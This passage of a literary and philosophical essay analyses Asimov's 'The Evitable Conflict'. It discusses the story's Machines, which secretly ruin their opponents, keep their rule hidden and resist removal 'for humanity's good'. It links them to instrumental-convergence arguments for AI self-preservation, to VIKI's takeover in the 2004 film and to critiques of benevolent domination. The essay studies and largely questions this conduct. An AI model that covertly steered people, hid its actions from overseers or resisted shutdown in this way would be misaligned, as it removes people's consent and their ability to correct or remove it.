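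She does make two predictions, but neither tests her explanation well. One is that Byerley will be unable to carry out his ban. Asimov doesn't say whether he ever tries. If he did, some of the most powerful people in industry would probably fight him with lawsuits and obstruction, even if the Machines did nothing. His failure would support Calvin only if he met trouble that the Society couldn't cause. Her other prediction is that the directors of World Steel are losing their grip on the industry "or will". This sets no deadline, and directors often lose their jobs after a bad year.

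The closed vats at Tientsin don't fit Calvin's explanation. They are on Byerley's original list, but nobody names a member of the Society who worked there, and Calvin leaves them out when she goes through the victims. If the Machine closed the vats on purpose, it put a few thousand people out of work without removing an opponent. If it closed them by mistake, the Machines do make mistakes, and the surplus steel might be another one. Calvin's best answer would be that nothing went wrong. Ching says the men who didn't want other work have gone to a new plant in Ceylon, so the Machine may just have been moving production to a better place. In that case, though, Byerley mistook an ordinary change for an error at least once, and he may have done so elsewhere.

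Ching offers another explanation for the waste in his Region, which neither Byerley nor Calvin takes up. Waste is less than 0.1% of turnover, but it was nearer 0.001% in the Machine's first years, so the share may have grown as much as a hundredfold. He says that the yeast industry has become 20 times larger and that imperfections increase with complexity. Suppose that waste occurs whenever two plants get in each other's way. An industry with 20 times as many plants has about 400 times as many pairs of plants, and so about 400 times as much waste. Because output is also 20 times larger, waste as a share of output would be 20 times higher, or about 0.02%. This could explain most of the rise or only a fifth of it, because Ching gives only an upper limit for the present figure.

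The timing is a better argument against Ching. The canal was on schedule six months earlier, the mercury mines have underproduced only since the spring, and Szegeczowska mentions irregularities over the last few months. Gradual growth wouldn't make so many things go wrong at once. The number of Society members among the losers also counts against coincidence, especially since Ching mentioned Vrasayana as a curiosity without saying, and perhaps without knowing, that he was a member. But this evidence supports Byerley as much as Calvin, because both expect members of the Society to do badly.

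Byerley could tell the two theories apart by looking at members who follow their Machine's instructions exactly. If he is right, they should do as well as anyone else, but if Calvin is right, some should fail anyway, as Villafranca says he did. Byerley could also compare each steelworks' output with what the Machine told it to make. His investigators are already going through Consolidated Cinnabar's books, so he has the means to do this, but he proposes his ban before they finish.

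When Byerley asks Calvin how they can take a chance on her being right, she says they must.

| What is causing the errors | If Byerley bans the Society | If he leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines, on purpose | The Machines obstruct the ban | The Machines remove their opponents themselves |
| Sabotage by the Society | The sabotage stops | The sabotage continues and may get worse |
| Ordinary mistakes and bad luck | Innocent people lose their careers | A little waste continues |

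Leaving the Society alone is a bad choice only if Byerley's theory is correct. Even then, the errors are small enough that he has plenty of time to check the records before he does anything drastic. Calvin's advice is better than her argument for it, because Byerley should drop the ban for now whether or not the Machines are behind the errors.

### Survival as a means

Calvin says that the Machines' "first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." In her account, they value their own survival only because they must exist to protect humanity, just as a doctor in an epidemic might take care not to fall ill because her patients need her.

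Under the Third Law alone, a Machine would have to shut down if Byerley ordered it to. Once it believes that shutting down would harm humanity, the First Law requires it to keep running, and the First Law outranks any order. The engineers' safeguard of ranking obedience above self-preservation then stops working, although the ranking hasn't changed.

Researchers now call a goal of this kind instrumental, meaning that an agent pursues it for the sake of something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that advanced AI systems of almost any design will, for instrumental reasons, tend to protect themselves, guard their goals from alteration and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot whose only goal is to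 play chess. Even with no fear of death, it will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more games.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). His thesis is that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those help with almost anything. One such goal is survival, since an agent with a goal that extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. The agent therefore has a reason to try to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence.

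Calvin's Machines fit this pattern closely, but she argues from a particular goal rather than from goals in general. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it doesn't care about people, whereas the Machines resist removal out of care for them, which would make their resistance harder to recognize as a fault. Bostrom points out that software able to copy itself may not mind losing a particular body, as long as something with the same goals carries on. By that reasoning, the Machines should let Silver replace them with better ones that obey the same Law, but the Society threatens them because it wants no Machines at all.

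Some philosophers doubt that the general thesis holds for survival. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) considers a superintelligent agent whose desires are picked at random from all possible ones. It concludes that the agent would lean towards keeping its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but not towards survival as such. This doesn't refute Calvin, because the Machines' desires come from the First Law, so she knows roughly what they want.

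Another of Gallow's points does apply to Calvin's argument. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he doesn't try to become one because he would have to give up too much. In the same way, Calvin can show that humanity needs the Machines to survive without showing that it makes sense for them to remove their opponents in secret.

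Suppose the Society would have a 1% chance of getting people to abolish the Machines if the Machines did nothing. Suppose also that removing its leading members cuts this to 0.2%, but that people would abolish the Machines if they found out. If the chance of discovery is 0.1%, the total risk falls to about 0.3%, and the Machines do better to remove them. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the total risk rises to about 2.2%, and the Machines do better to leave the Society alone. Calvin assumes that they have made this calculation and that secrecy is safe, but Byerley noticed the errors within months, and she worked out the rest in an evening.

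The errors do harm even if nobody discovers the reason for them. Byerley, the head of the world government, believes that peace depends on people's trust in the Machines, and the Machines' deliberate mistakes give people a reason to trust them less. The errors have already made him fear a final war, although Calvin would say that the Machines are shaking the boat only "very slightly".

If the Machines preserve themselves only to serve humanity, they would also stop doing so once it no longer served humanity. Calvin tells Byerley that humanity might be happier in a farming society with fewer people and less technology, and that if so the Machines must be leading it there. Such a society would have little use for four giant computers, so the Machines might have to work towards their own removal. Asimov Reviews notes that they are missing from Earth in the main line of Asimov's later future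 history, and assumes that they eventually turned themselves off for humanity's good.

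## Is the ending meant to be a happy one?

At the end of "The Evitable Conflict", Byerley sees that if Calvin is right, the Society for Humanity is right too, and "Mankind has lost its own say in its future." Calvin answers that people never had any say, because they were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces they didn't understand. The Machines do understand these forces, and nobody can stop them. "How horrible!" says Byerley. "Perhaps how wonderful!" says Calvin, and she tells him that all conflicts are now evitable and only the Machines are inevitable. Then the fire in his study goes out and leaves a curl of smoke.

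The magazine story stops there. In the book, Asimov returns to the interview, where Calvin says she has watched the robots from the beginning "to the end, when they stand between mankind and destruction." She tells the reporter that her life is over and that he will see what comes next. He adds only that she has since died. The reporter had been horrified to hear that Byerley might have been a robot, but Asimov gives him no reaction to the news that robots run the world.

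### What favours each speaker

Calvin has the last word, and in this series she is usually the character who solves the puzzle. Byerley's tour also supports her view. None of the officials he meets is worried about famine or war. Ngoma's capital lies "in golden glory under a golden sun", and he asks whether it looks as if the human race is running out of initiative. The opponents of the Machines have lost status, but as far as Calvin knows they can all still earn a living. If the alternative is the final war that Byerley fears, their loss is small by comparison.

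The best evidence for Byerley's view comes from Europe. It is the only Region with a falling population, and it has produced nothing radically new in human culture for half a century. Szegeczowska doesn't keep a map of it on her wall. She admits that the peace of Greece under Rome was "a sort of death, but it was restful", and Byerley calls it an opium dream. The Society finds few recruits in Europe, and Szegeczowska says that Europeans can be trusted to follow the Machine. So the rest of the world may become like Europe once the Machines have dealt with the Society, though the East and the Tropics are still building and are a long way from that.

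Calvin's own examples also weaken her case. She suggests that the best future for humanity might be a farming society, complete urbanisation, complete anarchy or a society ruled by caste. The Machines know which, she says, and "they are going there and taking us with them." If that could mean a caste system, a reader can reasonably want to know more before calling it wonderful. Calvin also undermines Mackenzie's comforting idea that people will always be needed to ask the Machines the right questions. In her account, the Machines respond to the state of the world and to human psychology in general, whether or not anyone asks them anything.

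Calvin's last sentence is also odd because it calls the Machines inevitable, after Byerley began the evening by describing one conflict after another that people had wrongly believed to be inevitable. Neither of them remarks on the repeated word.

If Byerley is a robot, the robot is horrified on behalf of humanity while Calvin, the human, is delighted. His horror would then be hard to dismiss as wounded human pride, which Calvin says the Machines are trying to avoid.

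The fire is a weaker hint. Asimov describes it at the start as a "thoroughly domesticated" fireplace with no practical use. The flame burns behind quartz, and one button lights it, clears the old ashes and brings in fresh wood. Fire was one of humanity's first sources of power, and here it is an ornament tended by machinery, which is roughly what Byerley fears people will become. The narrator also compares Byerley's sombre mood to the sinking flame before Calvin gives her explanation. But the same button can light another fire tomorrow, and Asimov may let this one go out simply to show that it is late and the long conversation is over.

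On balance, Asimov seems to have meant the ending to be happy, with a reservation that he gave to a character he respected. He could have had events prove Calvin wrong if he had wanted readers to reject her view, and he didn't. But the word "perhaps" leaves them room to question it.

### What Asimov thought

Asimov took the premise seriously. In *Our intelligent servants*, he says that a robot needs little intelligence to do housework and asks why anyone should squeeze a powerful computer into a human-sized skull. He expects computers to equal the human brain and then surpass it. The Machines, which have no bodies and never move, already fit this division between simple robots and large computers.

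Asimov gave his bluntest opinion on whether such machines should be in charge at a college in Brockport, New York, in October 1976. Ingersoll (1987) published the transcript as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*. Asimov didn't expect robots to destroy their creators, because the people who built them would know enough to include safeguards. But he said that when machines became intelligent enough to replace human beings, they should. He argued that species had always given way to more efficient ones, and that *Homo sapiens* had no "divine right to the top rung." He thought people were looking after the Earth so miserably that the sooner something replaced them, the better for all other forms of life.

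Asimov's remark goes further than Calvin does, and for a different reason. She thinks the Machines' rule may be good for people, while he was thinking of the other animals and plants. In the story, the Machines look after 3.3 billion human beings and replace only a few executives. The remark shows that the idea of machines in charge didn't horrify him in 1976, but it doesn't show that he expected people to be happy under them.

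In the same conversation, he warned against assuming that an author believes the point of his own story. He had written dozens of stories to show that people need not fear robots. Then someone asked him for the ultimate robot story, and he decided that he could write one only by getting round the Three Laws. The result was "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), whose robots count themselves as human. When indignant fans asked how he could do such a thing, he answered that he had thought of a dramatic story and "wasn't going to allow my own beliefs to get in the way." By the same reasoning, "Perhaps how wonderful!" may not express his own view.

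One of the group, Jack Wolf, asked about a debate from around 1938 on whether the Earth should surrender to a superior civilisation if one invaded. Asimov had said that people should fight. He explained that 1938 was the year of the Munich agreement, when surrender meant surrender to the Nazis, and that as a Jew he would have been better off dead. He had since changed his mind because of thermonuclear weapons. An individual might prefer death to Communist rule, but he thought it foolish to kill the whole human race to avoid it, because a conquered people might win back its freedom some generations later. He added that he might answer the same question differently at different times in his life.

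Calvin's remark about robots standing between mankind and destruction follows the second line of reasoning. But Asimov argued for surrender because the survivors might one day be free again, while Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines are inevitable "for all time".

### Asimov's later stories

Asimov's fiction about computers and robots became gloomier in places after 1950. EBSCO's *The Robot Stories* names "Galley Slave" (1957) as Asimov's favourite among the Calvin stories and says it stands out for its ambivalence about the benefits of robots. In it, a professor tries to disgrace a proofreading robot because he fears that if robots take over the small tasks of scholarship, they will gradually take over the rest, and scholars will have nothing left to make with their own hands. Calvin beats him in court, but Asimov lets the professor explain himself at length afterwards, and he makes a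 better case than anyone in the Society for Humanity.

"All the Troubles of the World" (1958) is about Multivac, a huge computer that has almost ended war and poverty. Citizens regularly give it information about themselves, and it predicts crimes so that the authorities can prevent them. When it warns of a coming murder, they put the suspect, Joseph Manners, under house arrest, but the probability of the crime goes up. His son Ben asks Multivac how to get his father released, and it gives him a series of instructions, the last of which is to close a lever that would burn out many of its circuits. The authorities catch him just in time. One of them asks Multivac what it wants more than anything else, and it answers, "I want to die."

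Much like the Machines, Multivac arranges events so that people who think they are acting for their own reasons bring about what it wants. But Calvin says the Machines do this to survive, while Multivac does it to destroy itself. Asimov asks here what ruling the world would do to the computer, a question that doesn't arise for the Machines because Calvin says they have no personality. This doesn't prove that he had changed his mind. He said he built the story around the punch line of an ancient tale, in which boys ask an old sibyl, or prophetess, what she wants, and she says she wants to die.

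In *The Life and Times of Multivac*, which Asimov (1975) wrote for the *New York Times*, a few surviving people live under the complete care of the computer. One of them tricks it into destroying its own mind. When he tells the others that they are free, they only stare at him, and he asks whether this isn't what they wanted. Asimov published his stories about robots claiming to be human and a man who destroys a benevolent computer in the two years before he told the group at Brockport that machines should take over. Whether a story is dark or cheerful is therefore a poor guide to his opinions.

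His last novels suggest a more definite change. Robert Philmus later added a question to the conversation Ingersoll edited, and Asimov replied that by the 1980s he had decided psychohistory would get nowhere unless human thinking and social systems changed fundamentally. Psychohistory, the science he invented for the Foundation series, predicts the behaviour of whole populations as the gas laws predict the behaviour of a gas, without following any single molecule.

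In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robot Giskard lets the Earth slowly become radioactive to drive people out into the galaxy. He thinks this will be good for humanity, but he can't be sure, and the doubt destroys his brain. His friend Daneel goes on guiding human history for thousands of years while hiding that he is a robot. Eventually he works towards merging all humanity into one telepathic organism, partly because a robot could then see what was good for it. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) harm a few people for the good of all and show no sign of strain. Asimov apparently came to think that knowing what is good for humanity was much harder than Calvin had made it sound, although he still let his robots keep their guidance secret.

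### How critics read it

In *Perfect Servants*, William Stoddard (2006) reads "The Evitable Conflict" as a socialist utopia and describes it as almost a dramatised essay. In his reading, rich and powerful men who want economic freedom oppose a planned economy that is more efficient than any human beings could run. Asimov treats these men, in effect, as parasites, and the Machines neutralise them humanely. Stoddard points out that many science fiction fans of the 1930s and early 1940s supported "progressive" causes, which at the time meant socialist ones, and that robots offered a technical version of the same hope. He thinks Asimov accepted this vision as desirable.

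This reading explains why so much of the story is about steel, mercury and yeast, and why its villains are company directors. It fits the story's geography less well. Stoddard connects the Society with the North because the North includes the countries with the strongest tradition of economic freedom, but as he notes, it also includes the Soviet Union. The company that may have been ignoring its Machine has its headquarters at Nikolaev, a Soviet port in 1950, which is a strange choice if Asimov wanted the Society to stand for American capitalism. Byerley also thinks that the Machines have made both capitalism and socialism obsolete.

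Writers disagreed about planned utopias long before there were computers. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a central state runs society like a giant factory, and everyone owes it some years of industrial service. According to Aberystwyth University, this appalled William Morris, who replied in 1890 with *News from Nowhere*, a pastoral utopia in which machines do only the work that would be irksome by hand. Calvin's list of possible futures has room for both. Bellamy and Morris each tried to persuade readers to choose one of them, whereas Calvin's Machines would make the choice themselves and prefer not to reveal it.

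The Finnish scholar Jari Käkelä is more interested in who holds power than in who owns the factories. In *The Cowboy Politics of an Enlightened Future*, Käkelä (2017) uses "guardianship" to mean the constant management of humankind by enlightened heroes or other powers, and he traces it from Asimov's early work to his novels of the 1980s. He says people in Asimov's stories resent being managed, but the solution is seldom more democracy. More often Asimov concludes that the guardians must stay secret and outside the society they manage. The stories often have a second hidden elite behind the first.

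Käkelä doesn't discuss "The Evitable Conflict" in this lecture, but the story closely matches his description. Voters choose Byerley, who may be hiding that he is a robot, and above him are four Machines that hide what they do. In *Managing and Manipulating History*, an article on the Foundation stories and Robert Heinlein's "The Man Who Sold the Moon" (1949), Käkelä argues that a constant sense of crisis leads both writers towards authoritarian solutions. Byerley's plan to ban the Society also fits this argument. Just before proposing it, he says, "There is obviously no time to lose," though the crisis consists of a delayed canal and a small steel surplus.

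This makes Asimov sound like a defender of rule by experts, but Käkelä also sees the tension in his work. He thinks that the pleasure of solving a problem can crowd out ethical questions, and that Asimov risks losing sight of the people his heroes steer. Calvin's explanation, for example, solves the puzzle so neatly that a reader may forget to ask about the men who were working in the canal when its side caved in. Käkelä also quotes Asimov's remark at Brockport that science fiction teaches people to "pick and choose" among possible changes, but if Calvin is right, people no longer make those choices.

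Googe puts more weight on the Second World War, which began and ended while Asimov was writing these stories. She says that despite the war's technological horrors, he kept believing that technology could help humanity and even prevent conflict. On this reading, Calvin's last speech is sincere. Asimov had served in the army in the year after Hiroshima, before he wrote this story of a world that robots have saved from war.

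Other readers come closer to taking the story as a warning. The reviewer at Asimov Reviews sees a "golden picture" of a world under the Three Laws but dislikes its "sense of ennui and helplessness". He wishes Daneel had had the sense to turn himself off, as he assumes the Machines did. Social Science Space's *Isaac Asimov’s Critique of Algorithmic Thinking* (2025) presents Asimov as a critic of the way of thinking the Machines represent, because he often wrote about rational robots that ran into trouble with human improvisation. That is true of Speedy on Mercury, where Powell has to improvise a way round the Laws, but it is hard to apply to this story. Here the improvisers are the directors and engineers who resist the Machines, and Calvin's point is that the Machines have allowed for them.

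Deseret News (2026) says that the Machines have ended famine and unemployment and "are starting to glitch." Byerley fears such a malfunction at the start of the story, but he is horrified when Calvin concludes that nothing is wrong with the Machines. The newspaper's description alone would lead a reader to expect a story about faulty computers.

### "With Folded Hands"

*Astounding* had already published a far darker story on the same theme. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (July 1947), robots called humanoids arrive in an American town and offer to do everything for everyone. Their command is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." Property owners can sign over their property in return for lifetime service. The main character, Underhill, who sells a rival make of robot, refuses, so he goes bankrupt and a bank now run by the humanoids seizes his business.

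As Stoddard recounts, the humanoids then stop his wife from cooking, because kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces. They won't let her drive in the country, because human drivers have accidents, and they won't let her read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in danger. When someone finds this unbearable, the humanoids operate on his brain to remove the wish to rebel and the memory of rebelling. At the end Underhill, whose friend has just had the operation, assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy and that everything is wonderful, so that it won't operate on him too. Then he sits with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do.

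| | "With Folded Hands" | "The Evitable Conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Serve and obey people, and guard them from harm | The Three Laws, which Calvin extends from each person to humanity |
| Means | Contracts, bankruptcy, constant supervision and brain surgery | Economic plans, with small failures that cost opponents their posts |
| What people know | That the humanoids control everything, unless surgery has removed their objections | That the Machines give advice; only Calvin, Byerley and later the reporter hear that they do more |
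| What people lose | Work, risk, hobbies and finally the wish to complain | Their say in the future, and in a few cases their careers |

Stoddard argues that the commands given to Asimov's Machines and Williamson's humanoids come to almost the same thing. Williamson doesn't mention self-preservation, but his humanoids protect themselves anyway, since they couldn't serve or guard anyone if they didn't exist. Calvin gives the same reason for the Machines protecting themselves. Yet Asimov sees a chance to improve human life, and Williamson sees a threat to freedom. Stoddard compares this difference to the political quarrel of the time, in which liberals saw government agencies as obedient servants of the voters, while conservatives thought economic regulation used the public welfare as an excuse to destroy competitive markets.

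The comparison works better for Asimov's earlier robots than for the Machines. Robbie is an obedient servant, but a Machine refuses to explain itself when the head of the world government asks, and it ruins people who want to be rid of it. Vrasayana loses his plant to a competitor and Underhill loses his to a bank, without anyone breaking a law. By Stoddard's own test, "The Evitable Conflict" belongs about halfway between the two.

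Life under the humanoids is so much worse because they protect every person from every harm, however small, while the Machines think about humanity and mostly leave individuals alone. Szegeczowska puts out a cigarette while she talks to Byerley, and Mackenzie receives him over a whiskey. The humanoids would have taken both away, and the First Law seems to require the same. Yet the Machines direct all the world's industry, so they must also plan how much tobacco to grow. Asimov may not have thought about this, since doctors were only starting to publish strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer when the story came out. But it means that people in his world can still do unwise things, as long as they don't threaten the Machines.

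Williamson continued the story in a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), whose ending raises the same doubt as Asimov's. Stoddard says that readers can take it as favourable to the humanoids, and that Williamson may have meant this seriously or as grim irony, like the ending of George Orwell's *1984*. "With Folded Hands" leaves no such doubt, because Williamson shows what happens to people who don't say that everything is wonderful. The Machines could hardly have a better advocate than Calvin, though nobody threatens her or does anything to her.

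### The 2004 film

Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* takes its title, the Laws and a few names from Asimov. Will Smith plays Spooner, a detective who distrusts robots. A robot once rescued him from a sinking car and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown, because it calculated that he had a 45% chance of surviving and she had 11%. This is Calvin's rule about saving the greater number, applied to probabilities, and the film makes it easy to understand why Spooner can't forgive the decision.

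The computer VIKI runs the robot company's building and controls its newest robots. According to Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), VIKI decides that people can't be trusted with their own fate because they are destroying the Earth. At Brockport, Asimov had made almost the same complaint about people. VIKI then sends an army of robots into the streets, and they remove anyone who gets in the way. Nautilus calls Asimov's later law about humanity a "doomsday clause" because it lets robots justify local atrocities for the greater good.

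VIKI reasons much as Calvin says the Machines do, but the coup removes most of what Calvin and Byerley disagree about. In the story, they can't be sure that the Machines are doing anything, but people in the film can see robots outside their windows ordering them to stay indoors. The Machines take away a man's factory and leave him with a job, which Calvin can call a small harm, but nobody could say that of VIKI's killings. The film's Calvin helps Spooner destroy the computer, so only VIKI is left to argue that machines should rule people for their own good.

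The film also makes the problem much easier to solve. Spooner destroys VIKI's brain by injecting it with microscopic robots, the other robots stop fighting at once, and the city seems able to carry on without VIKI. Byerley couldn't do the same to the Machines. They plan the food supply of 3.3 billion people, and he agrees with Calvin that destroying them is the most likely way to wreck the world's economy.

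## Is it wrong to be ruled well and in secret by a machine?

Suppose Calvin is right that the Machines never make a mistake, work only for the good of humanity, and are bringing it about. Suppose too that Byerley was a robot and that his city never had a better mayor. Nobody could then complain about the results. Byerley is horrified anyway, so his objection must be to the arrangement itself.

Calvin replies to Byerley that people never had any say in their future, because climate, war and economic forces had always decided it. She adds that the truth would hurt them, the same reason she gave in "Evidence" for expecting a robot ruler to keep its nature secret.

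### The weather and the dam

By Calvin's reasoning, a village that depends on rain loses nothing if a stranger builds a dam upstream and sends down exactly as much water as the fields need. The villagers had no control over the water when their crops failed in dry years. They still have none, but they eat better.

But the rain fell on everyone, whatever they said about it, while the stranger can send less water to a farmer who wants to pull down the dam. The Machines treat members of the Society for Humanity in roughly this way. The villagers could also protect themselves against the weather by digging wells and storing grain, and the weather did not change in response. The Machines allow for what people will do, which is why Calvin thinks nobody can disobey them.

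The villagers might still prefer the dam, and a reasonable person might prefer the Machines to droughts and depressions. They would then be accepting a loss for a larger gain, whereas Calvin says there is no loss.

Calvin also exaggerates how helpless people used to be. In her own lifetime, most governments banned robots on Earth against her company's wishes, and the Regions chose to federate. Byerley has just told her that the colonial wars ended when the rest of the world decided it could do without Europe. War is an especially poor example of a force like the climate, because a conscript in 1914 was at the mercy of emperors and ministers. Byerley objects to being subject to someone else's decisions in the same way.

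Calvin is right that no single person ever had much say. One voter among 3.3 billion can hardly tell whether the vote still counts, which may be why the Machines can take over unnoticed.

### Kind masters

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that if computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. He relies on republicanism, a theory of freedom whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit.

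Many people think they are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want, an idea that Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. On that view, a slave whose master never interferes is free. Republican philosophers disagree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. A tax in a working democracy therefore doesn't dominate anyone, because taxpayers can challenge it in public and vote out the government that imposed it.

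The Machines seem to meet each part of this definition. Calvin says they have "absolute control of our economy", so they can interfere. They do interfere in choices that belonged to other people, such as who runs a canal project or an iodine plant. Nothing makes them accept a person's own view of his interests. Vrasayana may be quite comfortable in his new job, but nobody asked him whether he wanted a Machine to manage him, and he belonged to a society that objected to it.

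Pettit's rough test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would fail it, because people would pander to it as dogs and cats do to their owners. Nobody panders to the Machines. Ngoma calls his a convenience, and Szegeczowska says "Bah!" about hers. But Sparrow points out that the test assumes people accurately understand their relationships with others, and Ngoma and Szegeczowska don't know that the Machines are choosing who keeps his job.

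The best reply to Sparrow comes from the First Law. No positronic brain can be built without it, so the Machines, unlike a kind master who may turn cruel, can't turn against humanity. Their power would then be less like a master's than like that of a dam whose gates open automatically when the soil is dry. Sparrow considers a similar case, an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us. He says it tests the limits of our ideas about liberty, and that people would still be unfree if it could harm us should it want to. They would be free only if the AI could not act against humanity's interests at all, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that engineers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a machine with that limit would count as an agent.

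Asimov removes the first doubt by inventing the Three Laws. The second doubt might even help Calvin, who says that the Machines have no personality. If they aren't agents, being at their mercy would be more like being at the mercy of the climate. But she also says that they understand people, remove their enemies and keep a secret, which the climate doesn't do.

Sparrow also worries that a machine whose motives can't change would have a fixed idea of people's interests, which might come to differ from their own. The First Law doesn't remove this worry, because it makes the Machines serve the good of humanity as the Machines see it, while Pettit requires power to follow people's interests as the people themselves see them.

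Someone might also object that everybody lives among stronger powers. In the comments below Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett remarks that almost nobody on Earth shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. Sparrow could answer that other people check each other's power, and that citizens who can't persuade their government can in the end overthrow it, whereas Calvin says that nobody can stop the Machines.

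Sparrow concludes that researchers should reconsider developing AI if it might lead to superintelligence. Yet he allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. Byerley's world might be one of those cases. Byerley expects a final war if the Machines fail, and many people would give up some freedom to prevent that, but they would have to know about the bargain to agree to it.

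### Government House

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic defence of this kind of secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He was a utilitarian, who thought that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and he noticed that some acts do good only if nobody hears about them. A judge who quietly lets a starving thief go may do more good than harm, but if he does it openly, other people may steal and other judges may become careless. So it can be right to do in secret what would be wrong in public. Sidgwick saw that this opinion would also do harm if everyone held it, and concluded that people should keep the opinion itself fairly secret. He admitted that this sounded paradoxical, but thought the puzzle would vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians.

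A century later Bernard Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the official residences of British colonial governors. Under this arrangement, a few enlightened people act on the true theory, and everyone else lives by simpler beliefs that the few consider good for them. The few don't have to justify themselves to everyone else, and only they judge whether they are enlightened. Williams contrasted this with the ideal of a society whose ethical institutions don't depend on its members misunderstanding how they work.

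The Machines fail that standard badly. If Calvin is right, the directors of World Steel obey the Machine while believing they are defying it, and Mackenzie believes humans think of the questions. Calvin talks like a colonial governor when she says the Machines should change society "preferably without telling us", because people are too ignorant and prejudiced to see the good in anything unfamiliar and would resist it.

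Some philosophers still agree with Sidgwick. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2010 that someone who judges acts by their consequences should accept his conclusion, even though it offends common sense. But Sidgwick's usual reason for secrecy, that other people might follow a bad example, hardly applies here, since nobody is in a position to imitate a Machine. Calvin has two other reasons for secrecy.

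One reason to keep the Machines' rule secret is that the truth would hurt people. Doctors used to keep secrets from their patients for the same reason. In a survey published in 1961, about nine in ten American doctors said they usually didn't tell patients they had cancer. By the late 1970s, nearly all of them told their patients. Many patients wanted to know, partly so they could decide how to spend the time they had left. People who learned about the Machines might be upset and still be glad that someone had told them.

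Calvin's other reason for the secrecy is that people would resist the Machines' plans if they knew about them, and this reason makes the secrecy wrong. A surgeon who doesn't mention the risks of an operation because the patient would then refuse it takes the decision away from the patient, and by Calvin's account the Machines do the same to humanity.

A robot mayor's secret is easier to defend. In the 1950s, a politician in many countries would have lost an election if voters had known he was gay, and few people today would blame him for hiding it. Calvin would say that prejudice against robots is no better. But voters have at least one good reason to ask whether a candidate is a robot, because a robot has to obey orders and they don't know whose. Byerley's campaign is also entirely about whether he is a robot, so by hiding the truth he deceives voters about the question they think they are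 deciding.

Byerley does leave people a way to get rid of him, because a robot mayor has to face elections. Calvin also expects him to retire after a "decent term", which is the one limit she puts on a robot ruler in 2032. Her idea of a decent term seems generous, though, since Byerley is finishing his second term as World Co-ordinator twenty years after he became mayor. By 2052 she has dropped the limit and is pleased that the Machines, which have no term, will be there "for all time".

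In *Opaque Benevolence* (Dongre, 2025), Vardhan Dongre sees a small version of the same problem in today's chatbots. Developers give them instructions about what to say and what to refuse, which users can't read or challenge. Dongre calls this technological paternalism and wants AI systems to make their moral choices "visible and contestable". He thinks that moral conflicts in Asimov's stories, by contrast, are in plain view. This is true of "Runaround", in which Powell can watch the robot going round in circles, but not of "The Evitable Conflict", in which Byerley, the head of the world government, asks a Machine for an explanation and gets none. Chatbot users are better off than Byerley in one way, because they can press developers to publish the instructions.

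### Who decides what is good for humanity?

Calvin says that the best future might be pastoral, urban, anarchic or "completely caste-ridden", and that only the Machines know which. The Machines could perhaps predict how long people would live in each society, how much they would eat and how often they would say they were happy, much as they predict the demand for yeast. Someone would still have to decide how much equality is worth compared with contentment. Many people would think a caste society wrong even if all its members were satisfied with their places. More data wouldn't settle their disagreement with people who put contentment first, because both sides could agree on every fact.

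Calvin's phrase "the ultimate good of Humanity" also leaves open how that good should be distributed. A caste system might be good for humanity on average and bad for the lowest caste, and a law that protects humanity as a whole doesn't settle whether that matters.

People couldn't settle the question by waiting to see whether they liked the result either, because the Machines could change what they like. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that even an AI that faithfully does what people intend can take away their agency, meaning their power to control their present and future goals. The easiest way for such an AI to satisfy people's wishes may be to steer them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. In their simple simulations, an AI that could affect people's values changed those values drastically even when its influence was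 ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. They propose that designers measure the loss of agency separately and penalise it, instead of trusting an AI to protect agency while pursuing other goals.

Europe may already be an example. Szegeczowska is content with the dependent role that her Machine recommends for her Region. She could have reached this opinion by herself, but she has had the Machine's advice for about a decade, and neither she nor Byerley can tell how much of her contentment came from it. The approval of people living in a caste society a century later would be just as hard to interpret.

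Mitelut and colleagues concede that an AI that chose people's goals for them would quite possibly be safer, and better for their well-being, than one that carried out the goals they already had. Calvin believes that the Machines are such an AI, but she can't show it without a standard of well-being, and she has left that standard to the Machines.

### Consent, appeal and a way back

Byerley's horror combines three complaints, each of which can apply to a ruler without the others. People may never have agreed to the ruler, may have no way to contest its decisions, or may be unable to remove it.

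| Complaint | Byerley, if he is a robot | The Machines |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | Voters chose him, but were wrong about what he was | People agreed to take advice, and don't know that the Machines do more |
| No way to contest a decision | The courts, the press and the other politicians can all oppose him | A Machine won't explain itself, and another run of the Machine decides an engineer's appeal |
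| No way back | Voters can elect someone else | Calvin says that nobody can stop them |

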